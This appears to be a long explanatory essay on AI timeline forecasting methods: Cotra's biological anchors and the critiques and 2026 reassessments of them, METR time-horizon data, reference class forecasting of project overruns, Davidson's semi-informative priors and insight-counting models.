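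The correction also includes steps that AI builders can skip. If most of the luck was needed for the origin of life, that luck doesn't matter to someone who starts with simulated neurons. Erdil thought the problem was serious only if much of the difficulty came late in evolution, for example between apes and humans. In that case, he thought, evolution could not give a good upper limit on the computation needed.

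A commenter on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* wanted to discard the evolution figure because it fails to account for the success of deep learning. Erdil answered that an upper bound doesn't have to predict how little computation will be enough. He is right, but deep learning is still relevant to whether evolution needed luck to produce intelligence. Observers will always find that evolution produced them, however unlikely that was, but their existence doesn't guarantee that their engineers will succeed. Artificial networks have learned to write, program and prove theorems with less than 10^27 FLOP of training. Because this success isn't subject to the same selection effect, it is evidence that at least those abilities did not depend on a one-in-10^20 accident after the first neurons.

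## The Biological Anchors forecast and how it fared

A human upbringing takes about 10^24 FLOP and the evolution of animal brains about 10^41, a gap of seventeen orders of magnitude. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, added four anchors between these two and combined all six to forecast when *transformative AI* (TAI) would become affordable. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) describes TAI as AI that changes the economy on a huge scale, with world growth rising from about 3% a year to 30%. TAI isn't quite the same as strong AI, because a system that did only some kinds of work might have that effect, and a strong AI that hardly anybody used would not.

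Her method has four steps:

1. For each anchor, estimate how much training compute TAI would take with the methods of 2020, as a spread of probabilities.
2. Give each anchor a weight and add the spreads together.
3. Estimate how much training compute the richest project will be able to buy in each future year, and how far better algorithms will have lowered the requirement.
4. The chance of TAI by a given year is the share of the combined spread that is affordable by then.

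### Six anchors

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes roughly a thousand human upbringings | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Each learning step spans 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with steps of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Each learning step spans 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
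| Neural network, long horizon | Each learning step spans 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | none | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors have 65% of the weight. They all start from the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s, which Cotra raised to 10^16 because she thought engineers' designs would be less efficient. A network of the usual kind running at that speed would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The cost of training it is then

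training FLOP = (FLOP per second of experience) × (seconds per learning step) × (number of learning steps)

The last factor grows as the number of parameters raised to a power of about 0.8. For the short-horizon anchor, where a typical step lasts 32 seconds, her median implies about 3 × 10^13 steps.

Cotra called the middle factor the *effective horizon length*, which is roughly how much experience a system needs before it gets useful feedback. A system that predicts the next word finds out at once whether it was right, while one that learns to run a company might have to wait years. Evolution shaped people's ability to learn over whole lifetimes, so Cotra thought TAI might need training on a similar scale. But she also thought a system could avoid this by imitating experts, receiving ratings from people who know which actions lead to good results later, or applying what it learned on short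 problems to longer ones.

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. In one of her illustrations, a fixed share of the training data goes to skills that take a second, the same share of what remains goes to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. With a share of 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes. Lowering the share to 20% raises the average to 4.4 years and multiplies the compute needed for training by about 150,000.

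The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched among short genomes rather than all possible wirings of a brain, and that researchers might do the same. Cotra doubted they could do this soon. She estimated that it would require a network with less than a millionth of the usual number of parameters for the amount of computation it does. She also checked the idea against mice, whose genome is about as long as ours. If the idea were right, about $2 million would have been enough in 2020 to train a small system that could learn new video games quickly, but nobody had managed that despite several attempts. She still gave the anchor a 10% weight, mainly as a guess at how much of a normal network's training has to involve long horizons.

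For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied 10^24 by a thousand because AI systems already needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 had been trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft, had played for ten thousand lifetimes.

Cotra then adjusted all the anchors because nobody had built TAI yet. Training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that were enough for TAI, some company would probably have built it already, so she ruled out anything below 10^23 and treated figures up to 10^27 as less likely. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's spread and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28. It removed about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's spread and hardly affected the others.

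### From operations to a date

For the other half of the calculation, Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest national economy, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit. For the medium-horizon anchor, she assumed halving every two years and a total improvement of a thousandfold. With these numbers, its median works out as follows:

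| Year | FLOP needed with that year's algorithms | FLOP the largest project can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | 9 × 10^32 | 9 × 10^27 |
| 2035 | 2 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 2040 | 3 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^30 |

By 2040 the algorithms have reached their limit, and the project still needs about six times more computing power than it can afford. Cheaper hardware and bigger budgets close that gap by 2043. But the training run would cost $512 billion, somewhat more than the spending limit of 1% of US GDP, which delays the date to about 2044. If algorithmic progress slows gradually instead of stopping abruptly, the date is later still.

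The combined forecast is later than this because more than a third of the weight is on larger requirements. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The last figure could not have come close to 100%, because Cotra assumed that TAI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was enough.

Cotra's model gives very different dates with other people's inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* used answers from a 2022 tournament whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. They expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years and computing prices to halve every 4.1 years. Putting their median answers into the model moves the median date to about 2090. But they also forecast that the most expensive run up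 to the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, which was already too low in 2023. A forecaster who later helped write *AI 2027* replaced Cotra's parameters with his own and got a median of around 2030.

### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* attacks the whole method, including Moravec's version of it. His main objection is that Cotra's numbers have no connection to the quantity she wants to estimate, not that they are too high or too low.

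Yudkowsky's best illustration is about energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that strong AI would arrive in the year engineers learned to supply 20 watts to a computer. Brains and computers use power so differently that the brain's consumption can't be used to predict when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of computation. How much AI needs depends on what its builders know, and a figure based on brains, worms or genomes doesn't include that information. If the figure is the wrong basis for a forecast, putting a wide probability distribution around it or averaging it with five others doesn't help.

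He also argued that a forecast centred on 2050 leaves thirty years for somebody to find a better method, and that people would be looking for one. If AGI came in 2040, he expected it to come by a method that nobody in 2021 knew how to use. If it came in 2025, the method might already be known, but Cotra's estimate of what AGI requires would have been much too high. The first AGI might not even have the properties she was estimating, such as being a single enormous network whose parameter count determines how much data it needs.

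In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Carl Shulman defended the focus on computing power. The computing power available to AI researchers had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so he thought hardware explained more of the progress. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy was unconvinced and asked whether, if hardware can substitute for better ideas, any amount of it could make ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3.

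Paul Christiano's chess figures support both views. Modern software can match the program that won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation. Modern hardware lowers the cost of the same performance by much more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks more important. But software looks far more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old program can't reach that standard on any realistic computer.

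This is a serious problem for the first step of Cotra's method. She asks how much computation TAI would take with the algorithms of 2020, and for some tasks the answer may be like that of the old chess program. She allowed for this by giving 10% to "none of these", and said 25% would also be defensible.

### A limit or a best guess

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood the forecast's purpose. He had already argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that the method is useful even though most specific criticisms of it are right.

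On this reading, Cotra describes one expensive way to build TAI and estimates when somebody could pay for it. She doesn't have to assume that anyone will build it that way. If someone finds a cheaper method first, TAI will arrive earlier, so her date is a likely upper bound. Cotra had made the same argument in her report, and had warned that her model probably overestimated the chance of TAI in the very near future and underestimated it in the distant future.

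Yudkowsky answered that a method requiring a lot of computation sets an upper limit on the computation needed only if the method works. He suspected that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far above the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT-3 would probably work with decades of further innovation, though he admitted that he couldn't be confident of it.

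Karnofsky's argument answers the charge that Cotra had ignored new methods, but it doesn't justify 2052 as a best guess. Someone who knows only that a parcel will arrive by Friday shouldn't conclude that it will probably arrive on Friday. Cotra made a separate judgement, which the anchors don't support, that the reasons for expecting TAI sooner than her model predicted and the reasons for expecting it later roughly cancelled out. She therefore treated the result as a central estimate and gave 2050 as her own median.

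Yudkowsky also brought up "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that every AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Karnofsky replied that his own median was forty years and that some people who used the report had medians of fifteen or less. This range shows that the model didn't force a thirty-year forecast, but also that the forecast depended heavily on who was using the model.

### Growth three times as fast

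*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, looked back at the forecast in February 2026. Alexander relied on John Crox's 2025 review of a later model by Tom Davidson. Davidson had added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the growth rates in both models with measurements and projections from Epoch AI.

The comparison uses *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since a starting year. Cotra and Davidson had assumed it would grow 3.6-fold a year. Crox's figure is 10.7-fold, from 3.6-fold growth in training compute and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. When Crox put the new rates into Davidson's model, the forecast date for AGI moved to 2030.

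Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while Crox's figure is 200%. That difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from hardware, spending, and longer training runs, a factor the earlier models left out.

Cotra's estimate of actual computation was good. Her inputs for 2025 imply a largest training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, within about a factor of four of what Epoch AI's trend suggests for that year. She was partly lucky, because two errors offset each other. By 2022 she had raised her estimate of computation per dollar almost tenfold, since chips had improved, large companies paid less for them than she had assumed, and developers used more of their capacity. She had also become more doubtful that anyone would spend $1 billion on a single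 run by 2025.

Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her forecast she had studied least. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra used slower rates for transformative AI because image classification is a narrow task with a clear score, and researchers can work on it directly. Alexander thinks she adjusted in the wrong direction, because progress on an easy old task slows once people have found the obvious efficiency gains, while frontier systems still have plenty of room for improvement.

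If Crox's rate is right, Cotra's limits on improvement were also too tight. She allowed a hundredfold improvement by 2100 for the short-horizon anchor. At threefold a year, researchers would have reached that limit before the end of 2024.

But a threefold yearly gain may not be the kind of gain that Cotra's formula assumes. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress depends on scale. Some of it probably also comes from better data. A company that is scaling up does get these gains, but they don't show that researchers could now repeat a 2020 result of any size with a thousandth of the computation. A forecaster who multiplies the two growth rates as if they were independent may count some of the benefit of scale twice.

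Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research had identified a related weakness in 2022. Cotra gave the compute requirement a spread of many orders of magnitude but used single numbers for halving times, the input that turned out to matter most. Her result therefore looked more certain than it was.

### An economist and some aliens

Alexander concluded that Cotra got nearly everything right except one parameter. He also noted that the choice of anchors hardly affected the answer, because the high and low ones cancel out. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would give almost the same forecast.

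One of his critics found this defence alarming. The critic compared the forecast to one by an economist who predicts growth of 2.5% after giving some probability to the Second Coming and some to the arrival of aliens with advanced technology. The two extremes might cancel out, but a prime minister would still doubt the economist's other scenarios. The critic saw an anchor that consists mostly of worms as a similar reason to doubt the rest of the forecast.

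The critic also explained when rough estimates can be trusted. If a calculation multiplies five guesses, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. This fails if one of the guesses is irrelevant to the answer. Averaging several methods helps when they measure the same thing with independent errors. But Cotra's anchors are rival theories of what TAI needs, so at most one or two can be nearly right, and their average is only as reliable as the weights assigned to them.

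That is correct, but it doesn't make the mixture worthless. Spreading probability over rival theories is a reasonable way to express uncertainty if the truth probably lies among them. Cotra argued that it did, because neural networks had already learned to see and move with far less computation than evolution used. Yudkowsky denies that we can learn much from this argument, and we can't settle their disagreement by calculating averages.

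The critic also raised *test-time computation*, letting a model work longer before it answers. GPT-5 took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. If performance kept rising anyway, the critic argued, this was the kind of shift that Yudkowsky had predicted and Cotra's model left out. Alexander had mentioned this development but thought it too small to count as a new paradigm. Another reader added that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far it can replace training.

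Cotra's model has no term for test-time computation. But her report describes something very similar as a way to avoid long horizons. A system is trained to take short steps of reasoning, chains many of them together, and is then trained to imitate the result. Researchers therefore knew about this route in 2020. Yudkowsky's prediction that deep learning would need replacing has not yet come true. His prediction that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's median looks much better, though he had hedged by arguing that this would happen with or without a new method.

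### Which part has been tested

A forecast of this kind combines a requirement with a rate of growth. Anyone can measure the growth as it happens, but the requirement only becomes visible when somebody builds TAI. The following dates show when effective compute, starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in the middle of 2020, reaches each anchor's median at a constant rate:

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
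|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The dates in the first column are earlier than those in Cotra's own model because they leave out her limits and slowdowns. The second column leaves them out too, which makes its later dates doubtful. Reaching the evolution anchor in 2037 would take a training run costing about $7 trillion, even if hardware prices fell as she expected.

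The faster growth brings the medium-horizon date forward by nine years. At that faster rate, making the anchor a thousand times too high or too low shifts the date by only about three years. Alexander is therefore right that the growth rates caused most of the error. This also means a forecaster could have chosen quite bad anchors without anyone noticing.

GPT-6 Astra's training used 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is equivalent to about 10^30 FLOP in 2020 after six years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency. That is a hundred times the lifetime anchor's median and a tenth of the short-horizon anchor's. The lifetime anchor has lost some credibility because the world economy is not growing by 30% a year, but its spread was too wide for this to refute it. The other five anchors have barely been tested.

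Crox's date of 2030 doesn't test them either. Alexander finds it encouraging that the corrected model agrees with what people in the field now expect, but those expectations are also forecasts, and some aren't independent of Cotra's. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the training requirements in Davidson's model and a later one from Epoch AI both came from Cotra's method.

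If TAI arrives in 2028, that would suggest the medium-horizon anchor was too high. If it hasn't arrived by 2035, that would suggest the anchor was too low or that effective compute is the wrong thing to count. Arrival in 2028 would be consistent with Karnofsky's reading of the model as an upper limit, since an upper limit can be above the true value and still be correct. It would be harder to reconcile with Cotra's use of the model as a central estimate.

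### Twenty-seven hours

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, provides some evidence about horizons. It defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If the trend held, they would reach about 167 hours, a working month, in the autumn of 2027.

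Alexander treated two different measures as one when he used earlier METR results to argue that Cotra's short-horizon anchor had already been ruled out, since models can do tasks that last seconds and still aren't AGI. METR measures the length of the tasks a trained model can do, while Cotra estimated how much experience a model needs for each learning step in training. A model might get feedback every second during training and still be able to do tasks that take a day.

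Skills learned on short problems seem, to a large extent, to carry over to long ones. Language models get most of their training from predicting the next word, which has about the shortest horizon possible, yet they can now do work that takes a person more than three working days. This favours the anchors that require less training compute. The evidence is imperfect because companies also train models on longer tasks and don't publish how much that contributes. METR's tasks also have clear answers, unlike much of the work people do.

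The growth rates are still changing. Also in November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict unseen text, here the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. This counts against Yudkowsky's suspicion that such networks would soon stop improving, though developers have changed them considerably since GPT-3. It also makes it harder to correct Cotra's model by putting in the right growth rate, since a rate measured up to 2025 was out of date within a year.

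Cotra has revised her own forecasts several times. In 2022 she moved her median date for TAI from 2050 to 2040. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. They included a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research, according to an automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, which republished them. By early March she thought her software forecasts were much too cautious, as she explained on her blog in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The newsletter Import AI reported that she now expected time horizons of 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's figure of 27 hours in November suggests that she overcorrected, although the harder tasks make the figures difficult to compare.

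A few months later, in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she reviewed ten of her January predictions. One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a series of new theorems, she at first counted this prediction as wrong, then found the case less clear than she had assumed.

Other forecasters have turned to measuring what AI can do. In February 2026 METR published a simple model by Thomas Kwa in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, nearly double its author's earlier estimate. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of that essay, gives early 2030 as Cotra's date for a somewhat easier milestone, the point at which an AI company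 would do better to dismiss all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020.

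## Past research projects as reference classes

All the estimates so far depend on some idea of what strong AI would contain or how it would work. A forecaster can instead ask how long seemingly comparable projects took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this approach in the 1970s because they had found that people who plan a project from its own details are usually too optimistic.

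### Eight years for a curriculum

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how Kahneman joined a team that was writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Everyone wrote down how many months the team would need, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought the present team was slightly worse than average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

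Kahneman and Tversky called this kind of error the *planning fallacy*. The team had taken an *inside view*, predicting the project's outcome from its own parts and obstacles. Taking an *outside view* means setting those aside and predicting from how similar projects turned out. Lenat may have made the same mistake with his timetable for Cyc.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*:

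1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be truly comparable.
2. Work out the distribution of their results.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. On average, railways had cost 45% more than forecast and roads 20% more, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg blamed optimism for part of this, but he also thought some planners deliberately gave low figures to get their projects approved.

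### Software that costs twice the estimate

Software projects are an obvious reference class to try for strong AI. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) examined 1,471 information technology projects, costing an average of $167 million each, in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*. The average overrun was 27%, but one in six projects ran over by an average of 200%, to three times their budgets. Those projects alone add 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the others must have averaged about 8% under budget.

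*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) later reported on the costs of 4,677 projects, most of them much smaller. The median project cost what its managers had estimated, but the mean was 1.8 times the estimate. About one in ten cost more than twice the estimate. In the worst case, a job with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000.

The large overruns follow a power law. Among projects that cost more than twice the estimate, the share that cost more than x times the estimate is about

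(2/x)^1.3

By this formula, 5% of them cost more than twenty times the estimate, and the actual overruns for the most extreme projects were even larger. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest this happens because the parts of a software system depend on one another, so a problem in one can cause problems in many others. Cherniak had a similar reason for thinking nobody could debug a mind.

An average is of little use for overruns like these. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compares 23 types of project and finds that IT is the only one whose overruns have such a fat tail that the mean is infinite, so the average would keep rising as researchers added more projects. The true record is probably also worse than the 2022 figures, because they leave out cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to share data.

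These figures can only correct an existing estimate. A software cost formula gives seven person-years for Carmack's 30,000 lines. Multiplying that by 1.8 gives about 13, which still leaves out the time needed to find the missing insights. Flyvbjerg warned in 2006 that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about the method's validity and limits.

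People can also give up on comparison too easily. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg (2025) describes once assuming that no other project could help predict the cost of decommissioning nuclear plants. A Swedish official proposed using Flyvbjerg's figures for roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum, assuming that decommissioning would be riskier. Similarly, somebody with a budget for strong AI could assume that it is at least as unreliable as a budget for ordinary software.

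### Sixty-four failures

Nobody has a budget for strong AI, so Tom Davidson used a reference class to estimate the chance of success directly. His 2021 report for Open Philanthropy imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into the research and that it has not yet produced AGI. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost, which makes it strong AI with a price limit.

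He begins with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose that each year of research has the same chance of success, and that before the research began you thought every value of this chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n years of failure, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success in the next year at

1/(n + 2)

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66, or 1.5%. Each further failure would lower the chance for the following year. For the 16 years to the end of 2036, the result is

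1 − (65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81) = 1 − 65/81 ≈ 20%

But the same rule gives AI research a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance in its first ten. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Ambitious research almost never succeeds that quickly, so a forecaster who uses the rule starts out far too optimistic and will still be too optimistic after 64 failures.

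Davidson therefore chose lower starting odds. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in N, then after n failures

chance in the next year = 1/(N + n)

chance within the next m years = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. With starting odds of 1 in 300, the chance for 2021 is 1/364, or 0.27%, and the chance by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. These formulas also depend on how much failures should lower the estimate, and the most pessimistic setting that Davidson favoured reduces the 4.2% to 3.6%.

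With these odds, 64 failures reduce the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%. Someone who always expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success. Davidson concluded that a forecast much below 5% for 2036 has to come from an initial belief that AGI was likely to take hundreds or thousands of years, and can't rest mainly on the record of failure.

### Where the starting odds come from

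Davidson looked for starting odds in several classes. The table shows what each one implies if a year of research counts as one attempt:

| Reference class | Starting odds | Success within 100 years | Success by 2036 after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Laplace's rule) | 1 in 2 | 99% | 20% |
| Ambitious research goals, optimistic | 1 in 50 | 67% | 12% |
| Transformative technologies | at most 1 in 130 | 44% | 8% |
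| Mathematical conjectures | 1 in 170 | 37% | 6% |
| Ambitious research goals, conservative | 1 in 300 | 25% | 4% |
| Ambitious research goals, minimum | 1 in 3,000 | 3% | 0.5% |

For research goals, he listed 11 big achievements in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. He thought this class was the most relevant, because AI research is also a serious scientific field with an explicit aim. For transformative technologies, he assumed that two developments in history had changed work and society as much as AGI might, and that the chance of another depends on how fast technology is advancing. AGI is only one way such a change could happen, so this class gives a maximum for the chance of AGI.

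AI Impacts found that mathematicians solve about one in 170 notable open conjectures a year. Davidson thought this reference class had the best data but was the least relevant. The rate also depends on who or what does the mathematics, as AI's quick progress on the exponent of matrix multiplication showed.

He used another reference class to check that his odds were not too high. If scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, starting odds much above 1 in 100 for each would imply more than one success every twenty years, which seemed too many to him. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* similarly argued that the same odds should apply to mind reading and to medicine that extends life faster than people age.

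Davidson chose a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess, and said others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. The odds matter much more than the starting year. At 1 in 300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 3.1% if one gives less weight to years when technology advanced slowly.

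A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was, let alone give it a sensible probability. This matters less than it seems, because one can instead choose the odds by asking how likely success is within a century. The assumption that every year has the same chance of success is harder to defend. Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several steps in order. These made success in the early decades much less likely, but after that their results were within a factor of two of his other results, because the number of remaining steps is uncertain in such a model.

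### Researchers and computers instead of years

A count of calendar years treats 1957, when few people worked on AI, like 2020, when many did. Davidson's second version counts each 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI. He estimated that this total was growing by about 11% a year, whereas American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3%. A year of AI research is therefore worth about two and a half years in an ordinary field. The 64 years of failure become about 159, and the 16 years to come become about 40:

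40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1) ≈ 8%

The chance only doubles, because the faster growth increases the number of past failures too.

His third version counts each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. To convert the starting odds, he needed to know how much computation is equivalent to a given amount of research. Hernandez and Brown had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 44-fold in seven years, which is about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled in the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to five doublings of computation.

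On this basis, 1 in 300 a year works out as an even chance of AGI within the first 27 orders of magnitude of growth in computation. Davidson started counting from what a dollar could buy in 1956, and GPT-3 was about 18 orders of magnitude above that. If the largest run of 2036 cost $100 million and computing became a hundred times cheaper, there would be another 3.3:

3.3/(27 + 18 + 3.3) ≈ 7%

A $100 billion training run would raise this to about 13%. His final estimate for this version was 15%, mainly because he gave half the weight to a much later start date, when a training run could first match the amount of computation a brain does in two weeks.

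| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Davidson's weighted mixture | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The central mixture assigns a weight of 30% to each version and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. It gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2100.

### The range after six years

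Davidson's assumption of $100 million in 2036, which he called conservative, implies a largest training run of about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP that year. GPT-6 Astra's training exceeded this in 2026. So in the version that counts computation, all the attempts he conservatively allowed for the whole period have already happened.

In the version that counts years, the probability has instead fallen. If nothing built by the end of 2026 meets his definition of AGI, 70 years will count as failures and ten will remain, so the chance of AGI by 2036 will be 10/379, or 2.6%. Six years earlier it was 4.2%, and it fell even though AI systems learned to program and prove theorems in that time.

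Forecasters who look at those systems have become more confident. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how quickly opinion changed. The host recorded a video on why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before, but by the time he published it, expectations were already moving back toward earlier dates.

Davidson knew that his method ignored how close AI was to AGI, and he wrote that some people would consider this the most important evidence. He thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of 2020 were so far from AGI, but by 2026 it was making them too low. He offered the result only as a starting point to be combined with other evidence, so the range of 1 to 18% may have been sensible in 2021 even though it is a poor forecast now.

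The arrival of AGI by 2036 would not refute Davidson's central estimate of 8%, since events with an 8% chance do happen. But a forecast of 50% would have given that outcome about six times the probability. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, Davidson's estimate will have given the outcome a higher probability than the 50% forecast did, but by less than a factor of two.

### Counting missing insights

Another approach is to count discoveries instead of years. In 2018 the Median Group, a research organisation, listed the major insights behind modern AI, going back to Han dynasty China, and built an interactive forecast from the list. According to *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, the forecast assumes that AI progresses by accumulating insights, which are advances in understanding that let machines do more with the same resources. The group wanted to separate insights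 from the effects of using more computing power.

According to Epoch AI, the user of the forecast guesses what share of the necessary insights people have already found, or gives a spread of guesses. The model then assumes that insights at least as important as the LSTM will keep arriving at the same steady rate as they have since 1945.

The estimated date depends largely on the guessed share of the necessary insights that researchers have already found. As a simplified example, suppose that they found all the insights so far between 1945 and 2018, a period of 73 years. At the same rate, the rest would take another 8 years if those insights were 90% of the total, 73 years if they were half, and 657 years if they were a tenth. Researchers can use past discoveries to estimate only the rate, because nobody can measure the share already found.

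With a very wide spread of guesses, the model gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2030 and 15% by 2100, and its median date is after the year 3000. Members of Epoch AI's staff weighted five forecasting models by how much they trusted them, and gave this one 3%, Davidson's 28% and Cotra's 50%. The assumption that insights arrive at a steady rate is also doubtful, because they could come more slowly once researchers have found the easy ones, or faster as more people look for them.

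It isn't clear what should count as one insight, either. The transformer combined several earlier ideas, so it could be one insight or five. Insights also differ enormously in value. Some, like the two that Gundlach and colleagues singled out, help mainly in larger models, so their effect is hard to separate from that of computing power.

Lists of what is still missing have the same problems. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* names six: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Carmack's count of missing insights was similar, but he was counting short, simple ideas, and a problem as broad as reliability might require one such idea or hundreds. The essay acknowledges that the time needed to solve each problem is hard to predict, and also claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That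 claim is hard to accept for reliability, since METR found that models could complete much longer tasks at a 50% success rate than they could a year and a half earlier.

There may be no key insights to count. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises the possibility that people will look back after reaching AGI and be unable to find any. Its author used to attend a yearly computer graphics conference, where each year's films had something the previous year's had lacked, such as shadows or diffuse lighting. Viewers could see the pictures becoming more realistic, but they would have found it hard to list the missing components in advance.

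### Reference class tennis

Strong AI belongs to many reference classes because it is a software project, a scientific goal and a technology that might change how everyone works. One of the other models that Epoch AI reviewed treats it as the next great change in how economies grow. Based on how many times the world economy doubled between earlier such changes, the model gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2050 and 21% by 2100.

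Strong AI belongs to each of these classes, and the procedure has no rule for choosing among them. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Narrowing the class doesn't solve it, because the narrowest class contains only strong AI.

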